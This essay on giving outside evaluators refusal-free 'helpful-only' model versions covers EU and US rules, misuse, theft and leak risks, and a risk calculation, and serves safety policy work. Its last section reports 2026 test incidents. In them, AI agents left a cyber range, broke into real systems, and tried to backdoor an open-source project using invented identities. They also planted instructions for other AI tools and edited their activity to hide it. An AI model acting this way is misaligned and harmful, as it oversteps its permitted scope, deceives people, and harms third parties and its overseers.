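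In November, AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, which is better evidence of a return to normal. Help Net Security lists METR and Frontier Design as the model's other outside testers. Anthropic and AISI had also kept working together on at least one difficult problem, publishing a joint review of the July incident on 23 October. The gap seems to have affected Mythos 5.1 and perhaps the models launched in late September, and then ended.

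AISI depends on voluntary agreements for its access. A request from another government cut off its access to new models for several weeks, even though AISI had spent three years building relationships with developers and Business Standard calls it the best-funded government-backed body of its kind.

### Who is left out

The government bodies that developers name as recipients are American, British and Chinese. The Future of Life Institute survey doesn't name a university group as an evaluator for any of the eight companies. Individual academics may still have taken part in expert panels, whose members the companies usually don't identify. A researcher who hasn't been invited can study an open-weight model by removing its refusals, but can't do this with Claude or GPT-6.

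Specialist firms have a better chance of getting a helpful-only model, but the developer decides whether a test needs one. A firm that wants to investigate a danger the developer hasn't recognised may struggle to get the model it needs to show that the danger exists.

In its July edition, the Future of Life Institute said it found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral, which are among the companies with the least public information. Of the four, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. Outsiders therefore have no basis for believing that these companies share models privately, though this doesn't prove that they never do.

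Evaluators' published reports and public statements from the British government confirm that some of the tests took place. Outsiders can rarely confirm which version of a model was tested, because the developer creates it and the evaluator may have only the developer's word for how it was made. OpenAI's contract terms are confidential, so an evaluator's silence about its access isn't evidence of what it received.

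AISI's July test of Mythos 5 is one of the few cases in which someone besides the developer has described the missing safeguards. Much of that detail became public because the model had attacked a real project and both organisations had to explain what happened. Evaluators could provide similar information after routine tests by publishing the version's identifier, the dates of access, which filters were off and how often the model still refused. They could do this without revealing dangerous answers or secret test questions.

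## What codes, laws and agreements require

Most of the access described so far was voluntary, and the developer chose which version to share. The European Union has set out more detailed expectations. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply.

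The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, mentions helpful-only models by name once about testing before a model goes on sale and once about testing afterwards.

### Testing before release

Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks. Signatories must give these evaluators the kind of access that Appendix 3.4 requires for their own test teams. This access must be "adequate" and include, "as appropriate", the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists".

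It is unclear whether "as appropriate" also applies to the helpful-only version or only to the technical details listed before it. If it applies only to the details, evaluators should always get the least restricted version. If it applies to both, a company can sometimes withhold that version, but not just because sharing it is inconvenient, since the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

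A company would therefore have a good case for supplying a model with its classifiers turned off if that model rarely refuses the tasks, but the case would be weak if it refuses most of them. In biology, a company could also argue that harmless substitute tasks are enough. The company judges this first, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can question its judgement later.

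"If it exists" means that a company doesn't have to make a helpful-only model for evaluators. On its own, this wording would give companies a reason never to make one, but other parts of the Code require them to get as much out of the model as relevant attackers could, and to give test teams the engineering support to fix refusals that lower scores. Training a helpful-only version is an obvious way to do this, and once a company has one, the "if it exists" condition is met for outside evaluators too. The Code doesn't explicitly require the company to keep that version after its own tests end.

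Under the glossary, a company also cannot treat its helpful-only version as a separate product outside the assessment, because "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including advanced ones with "limited or no" mitigations.

#### The two exemptions

A company can skip outside testing if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, an accepted reference model, such as one that has already been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee a materially different way it could cause harm. A smaller version of a flagship model could qualify, but a new flagship will usually score too high.

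A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. One example in the Code of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the exemption to the AI Office.

Evaluators can't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. A fee like the ones OpenAI offers doesn't necessarily make an evaluator dependent. A small firm that gets most of its income from one developer would have more trouble meeting the definition.

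#### Time and security

The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, including time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. A company must finish its full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, so evaluators would normally need those days before launch. But the figure is an example, so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple automated test, and a human trial might need much longer.

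In return for access, evaluators must have their own security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. The company must consider the extra security risk of giving them deeper access. Contractors who could reach unreleased weights need background checks.

The Code's measures for protecting weights include encryption, multi-factor login and a register of every copy. A company must maintain its protections until it publishes or securely deletes the weights, so a helpful-only version kept indefinitely needs indefinite protection. At a minimum, the company must plan for attacks by insiders and by an outside team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must also plan for any other attackers it expects, which for the strongest models could include foreign intelligence services.

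The Code favours evaluators in the dispute over logs. A company must not undermine their tests by storing or analysing prompts and outputs without their express permission. A company worried about misuse could ask for permission in the contract. The Code doesn't address whether the company may reject an otherwise qualified evaluator who refuses.

### Access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers models already on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its reasoning if available, and the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations. The Code again gives the helpful-only model, "if it exists", as the example of that last version.

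This wording is firmer because "as appropriate" appears only in the list of ways to provide access, which includes an API, a visit to the company's premises, company-supplied hardware, and public weights. A company can choose among these, but can't use the phrase to justify providing the ordinary product instead of the helpful-only version. It can still claim the exemption for similarly safe models.

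Signatories must publish criteria for evaluators who want to apply. They can set stricter criteria and security measures for the helpful-only version, and share it with fewer people. In principle, a university group could apply without a developer's invitation, which would help academics, who have mostly been left out.

Evaluators also get some legal protection. A company must not retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they follow the rules, such as not deliberately endangering public safety. It can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings unless there are exceptional circumstances, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

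OpenAI's published terms require written approval and keep the outputs of non-public models confidential. These terms would be hard to reconcile with this limit, but OpenAI may use different ones for evaluators who test under Measure 3.5.

The Code could also make it clearer which version evaluators received. A signatory must describe the evaluators' access in a report to the AI Office, or have the evaluators describe it. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, which is close to the paired testing that Bowen and colleagues wanted. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only when it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may not learn which version outsiders tested.

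### Who signed, and what changed in August 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not listed. They can still sell models in Europe, but must show another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

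The Act's obligations for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models released before the obligations began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

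Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. A signatory that withheld its helpful-only model without a good reason would weaken its evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission would have to base any fine on the Act itself.

The AI Office first used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of formal questions covered model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. It dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the letters. The Commission has not named the developers that received the safety questions, but it could learn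 from their answers which evaluators have had helpful-only models.

### The Commission's own power to test

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself rather than rely on evaluators that companies choose. After consulting the AI Board, the office can do this to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company that fails to provide access.

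Article 92 doesn't mention helpful-only models, and neither do the access rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how evaluations work. But those rules are broad enough to let the Commission ask for weights and internal access, including "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The provider must make sure that technical or other constraints don't materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

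If a company's staff use a helpful-only version for their own tests, this wording very probably lets the Commission ask for it too. A company might object that the helpful-only version is not the model "concerned". The Code's definition of a model would count against that objection, but that definition applies only to the Code's safety chapter and doesn't determine what the Act means.

The regulation doesn't expressly require the company to train a helpful-only version if it has none. The Commission could argue that refusals are a constraint that impedes the evaluation. It could also request the weights and have its experts remove the refusals, although doing this well on a leading model would take more skill and computing power than the experiments on Llama 3 did.

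When the Commission tests a model, it can also make the provider turn off logging as far as confidentiality and integrity require. This involves the same trade-off as zero data retention.

| | Code, before release | Code, after release | Commission's own evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Signatories | Signatories | Any provider of a general-purpose model |
| Who does the testing | Independent external evaluators | Independent external evaluators who meet published criteria | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints |
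| Helpful-only model | Named, possibly subject to "as appropriate" | Named | Not named, but probably within reach |
| Duty to make one | No | No | Not expressly |
| Developer's records of prompts and outputs | With the evaluator's express permission | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk | The Commission can order logging off |

The Commission may struggle to use these powers often. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The Commission can hire experts, but when judging their independence it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many people with experience testing leading models gained it by working with the companies that make them. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but it could give a company grounds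 to complain.

### Arguments over a duty to share

In their 2025 paper, Bowen and colleagues also called for government access, and their survey of vague and missing results supports the idea.

A more specific proposal is for developers to offer government institutes and specialist evaluators at least a helpful-only model, with no filters running, before release. Developers need this version for good internal tests anyway, so sharing it should take little extra work. That argument was easier to accept when models could give little real help with weapons. Anthropic now treats Mythos 5 as having reached its CB-1 threshold, so the security of each recipient matters much more.

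*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues against a broad duty. The document names no author. It argues that the Act allows companies to choose internal or external testing, so the Code should encourage outside assessment rather than require it. It also says that few outsiders are qualified to assess these risks and that the science of evaluation is young, so compulsory outside testing would use up limited resources without a clear benefit.

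The submission proposes encouraging outside testing before release when the model poses more risk than existing ones, the company lacks the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors are available. It also recommends flexibility in place of the draft's emphasis on "white- or grey-box access", meaning full or partial access to a model's internals. Its alternatives include bug bounties and letting outsiders contribute to the company's own tests.

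The shortage of assessors is a serious problem, and the final Code partly addresses it by excusing companies that search for assessors and find none. The condition about expertise is much less convincing, because outside evaluators also provide independence, which even a highly skilled company can't supply itself. A bug bounty on the finished product can reveal weak safeguards, but it reveals little about what the model could do without them.

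The objection to white- and grey-box access is also weaker for helpful-only models, because evaluators can use them without seeing their internals. A company could therefore protect its trade secrets and still let outsiders measure what the model does without refusals. The submission's wider objection, that outside testing should remain optional, would still apply.

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

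CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested that the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. Britain has not yet made testing compulsory. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation. A British law would need to specify which version of a model companies must submit, as well as the test, or a company could comply by submitting a version that refuses the most important questions.

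In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for AI companies and the federal government to cooperate on releases. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes an early case in which a developer said on 26 June that it had previewed its new models' capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. The government can therefore influence a launch without a law that requires access. But previewing a model's capabilities doesn't necessarily involve giving officials a version without safety training to test.

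### The June 2026 export directive

American law can also stop a developer from sharing a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate these users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

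The directive required a licence before Anthropic could export the models or transfer them to any foreign person. The department treated an AI model itself as a controlled item and remote use through an API as an export, and Mayer Brown calls both steps unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

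For foreign institutes, the most important part of the directive is its treatment of remote access. Most outside evaluators work remotely, and under the directive, keeping the weights on American servers no longer avoided export controls. Anthropic would have needed a licence to give UK AISI access, even if both wanted the test to go ahead. It would also have needed one to give access to a foreign scientist on an expert panel in the United States.

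The directive covered the Mythos and Fable models by name. Nothing in Mayer Brown's account suggests an exception for test versions, so a helpful-only copy of Mythos 5 would presumably have needed a licence too. Removing its refusals was unlikely to help justify an exemption, because the reported concern was that researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and gained access to its hacking skills.

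On 26 June, the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, the department ended the requirement for both models in a letter stating that a licence is "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

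Foreign institutes have not needed a licence for these models since then, but the withdrawal didn't settle whether the department had the authority to require one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already challenged the directive in court. Mayer Brown noted that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

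Washington later delayed British testing, probably including AISI's access to Mythos 5.1, through a request rather than a licence. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and still lacked access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. This would address a weakness in AISI's voluntary agreements, since a company can't promise to ignore an order from its own government. A useful guarantee would also have to specify which model versions it covers.

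A new American restriction could put a company in conflict with European law if the Commission demanded access to a model and the United States required a licence to provide it. The Code lets signatories redact their reports to the AI Office where national security law requires it, but its provisions on evaluators' access have no equivalent exception. The June directive ended about a month before the Commission could enforce its demands, so no company has yet faced this conflict.

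## The risk of misuse, theft and leaks

The US government's June 2026 directive reportedly followed a discovery that researchers could get past the safeguards on an ordinary release. A helpful-only model has no such safeguards, so anyone with access can ask it for help with an attack straight away. An evaluator could misuse the model, an outsider could steal an evaluator's credentials, dangerous answers or test records could leak, or a thief could take the weights. These risks differ mainly in how long the attacker benefits and what the developer can still do afterwards.

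Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of security risk in outside testing and rate how much each kind of access contributes to them. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, a medium rating means the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of these seven risks. The table below matches each route to harm with its closest category.

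| Route to harm | Closest category | Access involved | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator misuses the model | Weaponisation | Queries | Medium |
| An outsider steals credentials | Credential compromise; access persistence | Queries | Medium for both |
| Answers or test records leak | Accidental exposure | Evaluation data and results | High |
| A thief takes the weights | Model theft | Reading the model's internals | High |

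Access persistence is access that continues after the agreed period ends. The other categories are jailbreaks, manipulation of the model itself (for instance, by poisoning its training data), and capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model.

Hurel and colleagues based their risk ratings on research, public incidents and expert opinion, and they call the ratings indicative. The ratings suit a model that still refuses harmful requests. Ordinary queries are rated a high risk for jailbreaks but only a medium risk for weaponisation, presumably because an attacker usually has to get past the refusals first. A helpful-only model removes that step, so "medium" probably understates the weaponisation risk of letting someone query one.

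### Misuse by an evaluator

Charnock and colleagues describe, as an extreme case, a malicious evaluator who wants to carry out a cyberattack and gets help from a helpful-only model.

Such an evaluator gains a skilled assistant and a good cover. A long run of requests for malware would look suspicious on a public account but looks like normal work on an evaluator's account.

The developer can end an evaluator's access, but the evaluator keeps whatever the model has already produced. Losing access should hurt an attacker more in biology than in hacking. A working exploit is a finished tool, so someone who copies it on the last day of testing loses little when the account closes. A biological weapon would probably take months of laboratory work, and the model could no longer help diagnose failures. The attacker's plan might also be incomplete, since experts found critical gaps in all five of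 the plans that teams made with Mythos 5.

Vetting and logs are the main protections, as long as somebody other than the tester reads the logs. Hurel and colleagues also recommend interfaces that allow only the agreed task. For example, a developer could leave its biology classifiers on while a security firm tests a helpful-only model's hacking ability. The firm would lose nothing it needs, and a dishonest employee would find it much harder to get help with a pathogen.

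Screening a government's testers would do little to stop that government from using its access to prepare its own operations, because the testers would be following instructions. The government might consider this legitimate, while the developer or another country would call it misuse. The developer would have to rely on the terms of the agreement and on seeing enough of the prompts to enforce them. Specialists from the National Security Agency, which also spies on foreign networks, helped to test OpenAI's o1, but NIST's account of those tests gives no sign that anything like this happened.

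### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals an evaluator's key can do almost anything the evaluator can, without being vetted and under the evaluator's name. Criminals already trade in ordinary AI accounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes underground markets that sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise to replace the credentials for free if the developer blocks the account.

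They can make that promise because there are so many ordinary accounts to steal. Far fewer accounts can reach a helpful-only model, so a thief who loses one can't easily get another, which makes revoking a stolen key much more effective. But this scarcity also makes each key more valuable and more likely to attract a patient attacker, such as an intelligence service.

Thieves have also become more ambitious. According to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, the cloud security company Sysdig saw attackers in 2024 using stolen credentials to get AI services for free. About two years later, Sysdig found attackers using an exposed model to power an automated attack tool that they were still testing. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal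 credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

How long a thief keeps access depends partly on how heavily they use it. The attacker who stole METR's key kept access for three weeks despite very heavy use. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told IT Brew that someone using two billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one) might cause a visible spike, while a lighter user could go unnoticed. Planning an attack might take only a few hundred questions, so spending alerts will catch thieves who resell access more reliably than those planning attacks, who are the most worrying.

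Access keys that expire within days limit the damage from theft and leaks. OpenAI also requires members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to log in with passkeys or physical security keys. These protect a person's login but are less useful for capability tests, which usually run from a program that has to store its own access key.

### Leaked answers and test records

Someone who obtains test records may get a model's most dangerous answers without having access to the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts could contain information about specific pathogens, the software that testers built around a model, or weaknesses in its safeguards. Their warning is about the developer's transcripts, but an evaluator's records could contain the same information.

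Some of this information loses its value quickly. An exploit stops working when the software's owner fixes the flaw, and a jailbreak stops working when the developer blocks it. But a correct laboratory protocol stays correct, and nobody can recall a text file once it has spread.

An evaluator's notes can be more dangerous than the model's raw answers. If the experts who noticed that Mythos 5.1 had guessed dose figures wrote down what was wrong and how to fix it, a leaked file would include their corrections. Evaluators could reduce this risk by storing grades separately from transcripts and by recording that a step was wrong without giving the correct one.

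Hurel and colleagues cite a contractor that left a folder open to anyone on the internet. The folder held guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Its contents were fairly harmless, and there is no evidence that anyone misused them, but the same kind of mistake could just as easily expose a biology transcript.

To limit such leaks, Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting details that the results don't depend on and giving high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security. Deleting records early would also help, but evaluators need transcripts to check for leftover refusals and to defend their conclusions if the developer disputes them.

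### Stolen weights

A thief who has the weights can use the model without logs, rate limits or account bans, and can train it further. The developer can't switch it off. The thief's advantage lasts until better models are freely available, which could take months or years.

If a model's weights are stolen, it matters little whether the copy is helpful-only. A thief with the ordinary weights could train the refusals away, and a group able to steal a leading model probably has the skill to do it well. Developers should guard both sets of weights equally well. But a user who can only send prompts can't retrain the model, so its refusals are a real obstacle.

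The thief would also need powerful computers, but might be able to hijack someone else's. LB.ua reports that criminals and state-linked groups already break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victim's expense.

Evaluators who work through an API never receive the weights, but Charnock and colleagues note that deep access to a model's internals makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model.

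Even without that access, an evaluator could make a partial copy through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. Hurel and colleagues count this as model theft and rate the risk from ordinary queries as medium. They cite OpenAI's statement in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have distilled its models. A helpful-only model would give answers that the public version withholds, so the copy could learn to give them too, and it would keep working after the developer revoked the evaluator's access. Distillation and honest testing both take a great many queries, so the developer would have to look for unusual patterns as well as high volume.

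### What sharing adds to the existing risk

A developer that tests its own models already has the helpful-only version, staff who can query it, and records of its answers. Refusing to share the model with outside evaluators removes none of the risks these create. If evaluators work through the developer's API, sharing adds risks from their staff, accounts and records, but creates no new copy of the weights. Ten outside biologists add little risk if hundreds of the company's employees can already query the model, but a lot if only five can.

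The added danger also depends on what an attacker could do without the helpful-only version. Hurel and colleagues describe a criminal who used Claude's publicly available coding tool to automate reconnaissance, credential theft and break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The testers from Trajectory Labs got working exploits by combining Fable 5.1 with a weaker model.

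Jailbreaking takes effort, and the developer may close the account or fix the weakness. On Fable 5.1, an attacker has to defeat the classifiers just to reach the newer model's hacking skills. A helpful-only model usually complies at the first request and keeps complying. Its advantage over a jailbroken model is probably greatest in biology and hacking, which the classifiers guard most closely, and in long projects, where a jailbreak would have to keep working for hundreds of steps. Someone running an influence campaign might do nearly as well with the public model by describing the work as marketing.

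Experts also disagree about how dangerous the underlying models are. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote in a letter that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. The signatories wanted the government to lift its directive against the models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, had told a hearing that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours.

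Neither statement compares the same model with and without refusals. A developer could make that comparison by giving the same tasks to two equally skilled teams, one using the helpful-only version and the other using the public product with permission to jailbreak it. The difference in what the teams achieved and how long they took would be a fair estimate of what a hostile evaluator gains from the helpful-only version.

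Attackers can also use open-weight models, which they can run privately and strip of refusals. Defenders use them for similar reasons. Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July break-in because the guardrails on commercial models usually block forensic queries, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). A helpful-only version of a leading closed model therefore adds danger only where it is more capable than the best open model, and only until open models catch up.

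### Known cases of unauthorised access

The clearest case is that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a small number of companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, on 7 April 2026 so that they could look for flaws in their software. Members of a private channel on the chat platform Discord gained access to it the same day.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's systems, according to Fortune (2026). The group combined this access with a guess at the model's online address, based on what it knew of Anthropic's naming habits. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that knowledge to a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, where hackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data.

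Bloomberg reported the access two weeks later, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. The group still had access then. The next day, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had detected no breach beyond those systems (CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

The intruders had avoided hacking tasks and asked for simple things such as websites, reportedly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. Monitoring for dangerous requests would therefore have found little. The intruders chose to hold back, and a hostile group could have used the same two weeks to do harm.

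The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach to relying on vendors' environments, rather than technical controls, to restrict the model. Evaluators' environments could have the same weakness. Keeping a model's address secret gives little protection if someone who finds it can get in with a contractor's ordinary login.

Mythos Preview was a restricted release, and none of these accounts describes it as helpful-only. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) adds that the group reportedly reached other unreleased Anthropic models, but doesn't specify which versions. The other known cases don't involve a helpful-only model. The key stolen from METR gave access only to public models, and the LLaMA weights leaked in 2023 were from the model Meta had meant to share with researchers.

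The lack of a public case is weak evidence that sharing is safe, because few outsiders have had helpful-only models and there have been few chances for anything to go wrong. If developers had, hypothetically, shared such models 20 times without incident, the risk each time could still be as high as 14%, since a 14% risk would produce no incidents in 20 attempts about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without incident. These figures also assume that every incident becomes known, which is doubtful when evaluators work under zero data retention. In the Mythos case, the public learned of the intrusion because someone involved told a journalist.

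### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how these risks could weigh against the benefit of testing. All the numbers in it are invented.

Four evaluators receive remote access to a helpful-only model. Each carries a 0.1% chance of hostile use, whether by a dishonest employee or by someone who steals a key. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one case is

q = 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴ ≈ 0.4%

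The tests have a 2% chance, *b*, of preventing a release with inadequate safeguards. Call the harm from that release *R* and the harm from hostile use *H*. Sharing pays when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the harm it can be expected to cause:

b × R > q × H, or H / R < b / q

Here *b* / *q* is 2% divided by 0.4%, or 5, so sharing is worthwhile unless hostile use would do more than about five times the harm of the bad release.

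That condition looks fairly easy to meet for remote access. A badly protected release gives all its users, some of them hostile, access to the model, while a misused test account serves one person or group. Misuse of a test account could still do more than five times the harm of a badly protected release if the attacker were unusually capable or if the developer would have repaired the release within days.

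*H* should include only the harm that sharing adds. If the attacker could have done four-fifths of the damage with a jailbroken public model, sharing is responsible for the remaining fifth, and the limit on total damage rises from five times *R* to 25 times *R*. Similarly, if the developer's own tests would have stopped the release anyway, the evaluators should get no credit for preventing it in *b*.

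The answer changes when the developer gives evaluators the weights. Each evaluator then holds a copy that someone could steal until the evaluator destroys it, so the example raises the chance per evaluator to 1%.

| Invented case | Chance of hostile use or theft | Chance of preventing a bad release | Sharing pays if *H* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access, four careful evaluators | 0.4% | 2% | 5 × *R* |
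| Remote access, one of the four careless (1%) | 1.3% | 2% | 1.5 × *R* |
| Weights, four evaluators | 3.9% | 2% | 0.5 × *R* |
| Weights, with better tests as a result | 3.9% | 3% | 0.8 × *R* |

In the second case, most of the risk comes from one careless evaluator. A developer should therefore judge each evaluator separately and consider what its tests would add to those of the others. A fourth firm that repeats the work of the other three adds very little benefit but still adds its full share of the risk.

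Handing over the weights raises *H* and lowers the limit on it. A thief could publish them, and anyone with enough computing power could then use the model indefinitely. The developer can usually repair a bad release by tightening its filters or withdrawing the model. The theft would probably do far more harm than the release, yet the third row requires it to do no more than half as much. On these numbers, handing over the weights is not worth the risk, and somewhat better tests would not change that.

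Nobody has measured any of the inputs, and the ratio of *H* to *R* compares two disasters that haven't happened. Hurel and colleagues rate risks as low, medium or high without giving probabilities, and they note that companies disclose few incidents. Anthropic has changed its defences because of UK AISI's findings, but nobody can tell how often a release would otherwise have gone ahead with inadequate safeguards.

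The result is also sensitive to small changes. If the chance of hostile use is 0.5% per evaluator instead of 0.1%, the limit for remote access falls from five times *R* to about *R*. No existing record of outside testing is long enough to distinguish those two rates.

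## Test incidents of 2026 involving models with safeguards lowered

In July 2026, AI models attacked real people and organisations during good-faith tests, though nobody had told them to. In at least some of these tests, the evaluators or developers had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards. These incidents differ from misuse, theft and leaks, which all start with a person doing or allowing something wrong.

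### AISI's July tests

UK AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) with one it already used. In each run, an AI agent had to break into the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI set up the test to resemble an attack by a capable human. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents ran on virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems.

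On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour and went through the transcripts. They found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs since 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project unrelated to the test. It wrongly believed this would get it into the range. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

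Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI (2026), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved an access token that another company's agent had left in public. In the other, the model exposed a server holding attack software to the internet, but the setup didn't work.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the two models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI hasn't established that it tested them under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind.

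The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They had 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each, and a model that misbehaves in a fifth of its runs has roughly a one in eight chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

AISI found no evidence that the attempts caused real-world harm. It acknowledges that several failed because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

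The models in these tests ran without classifiers but, unlike helpful-only models, still had their safety training. AISI cites that training as a reason it gave the agents sparse instructions, which did not tell them to avoid deceiving people. It says such warnings hadn't seemed necessary for "models with alignment training".

#### The causes AISI identified

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to finish a hard task and kept looking for new routes when the obvious ones failed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted network. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

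The prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch runs in real time. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admits it was too slow to reconsider as they improved.

### Tests that should have been offline

On 29 July, Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GPT-5, told OpenAI that a configuration error had connected a capture-the-flag test to the public internet. The models had been told they were offline. In one test, the target's invented name matched a real domain, so a model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI reported a few days later that Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

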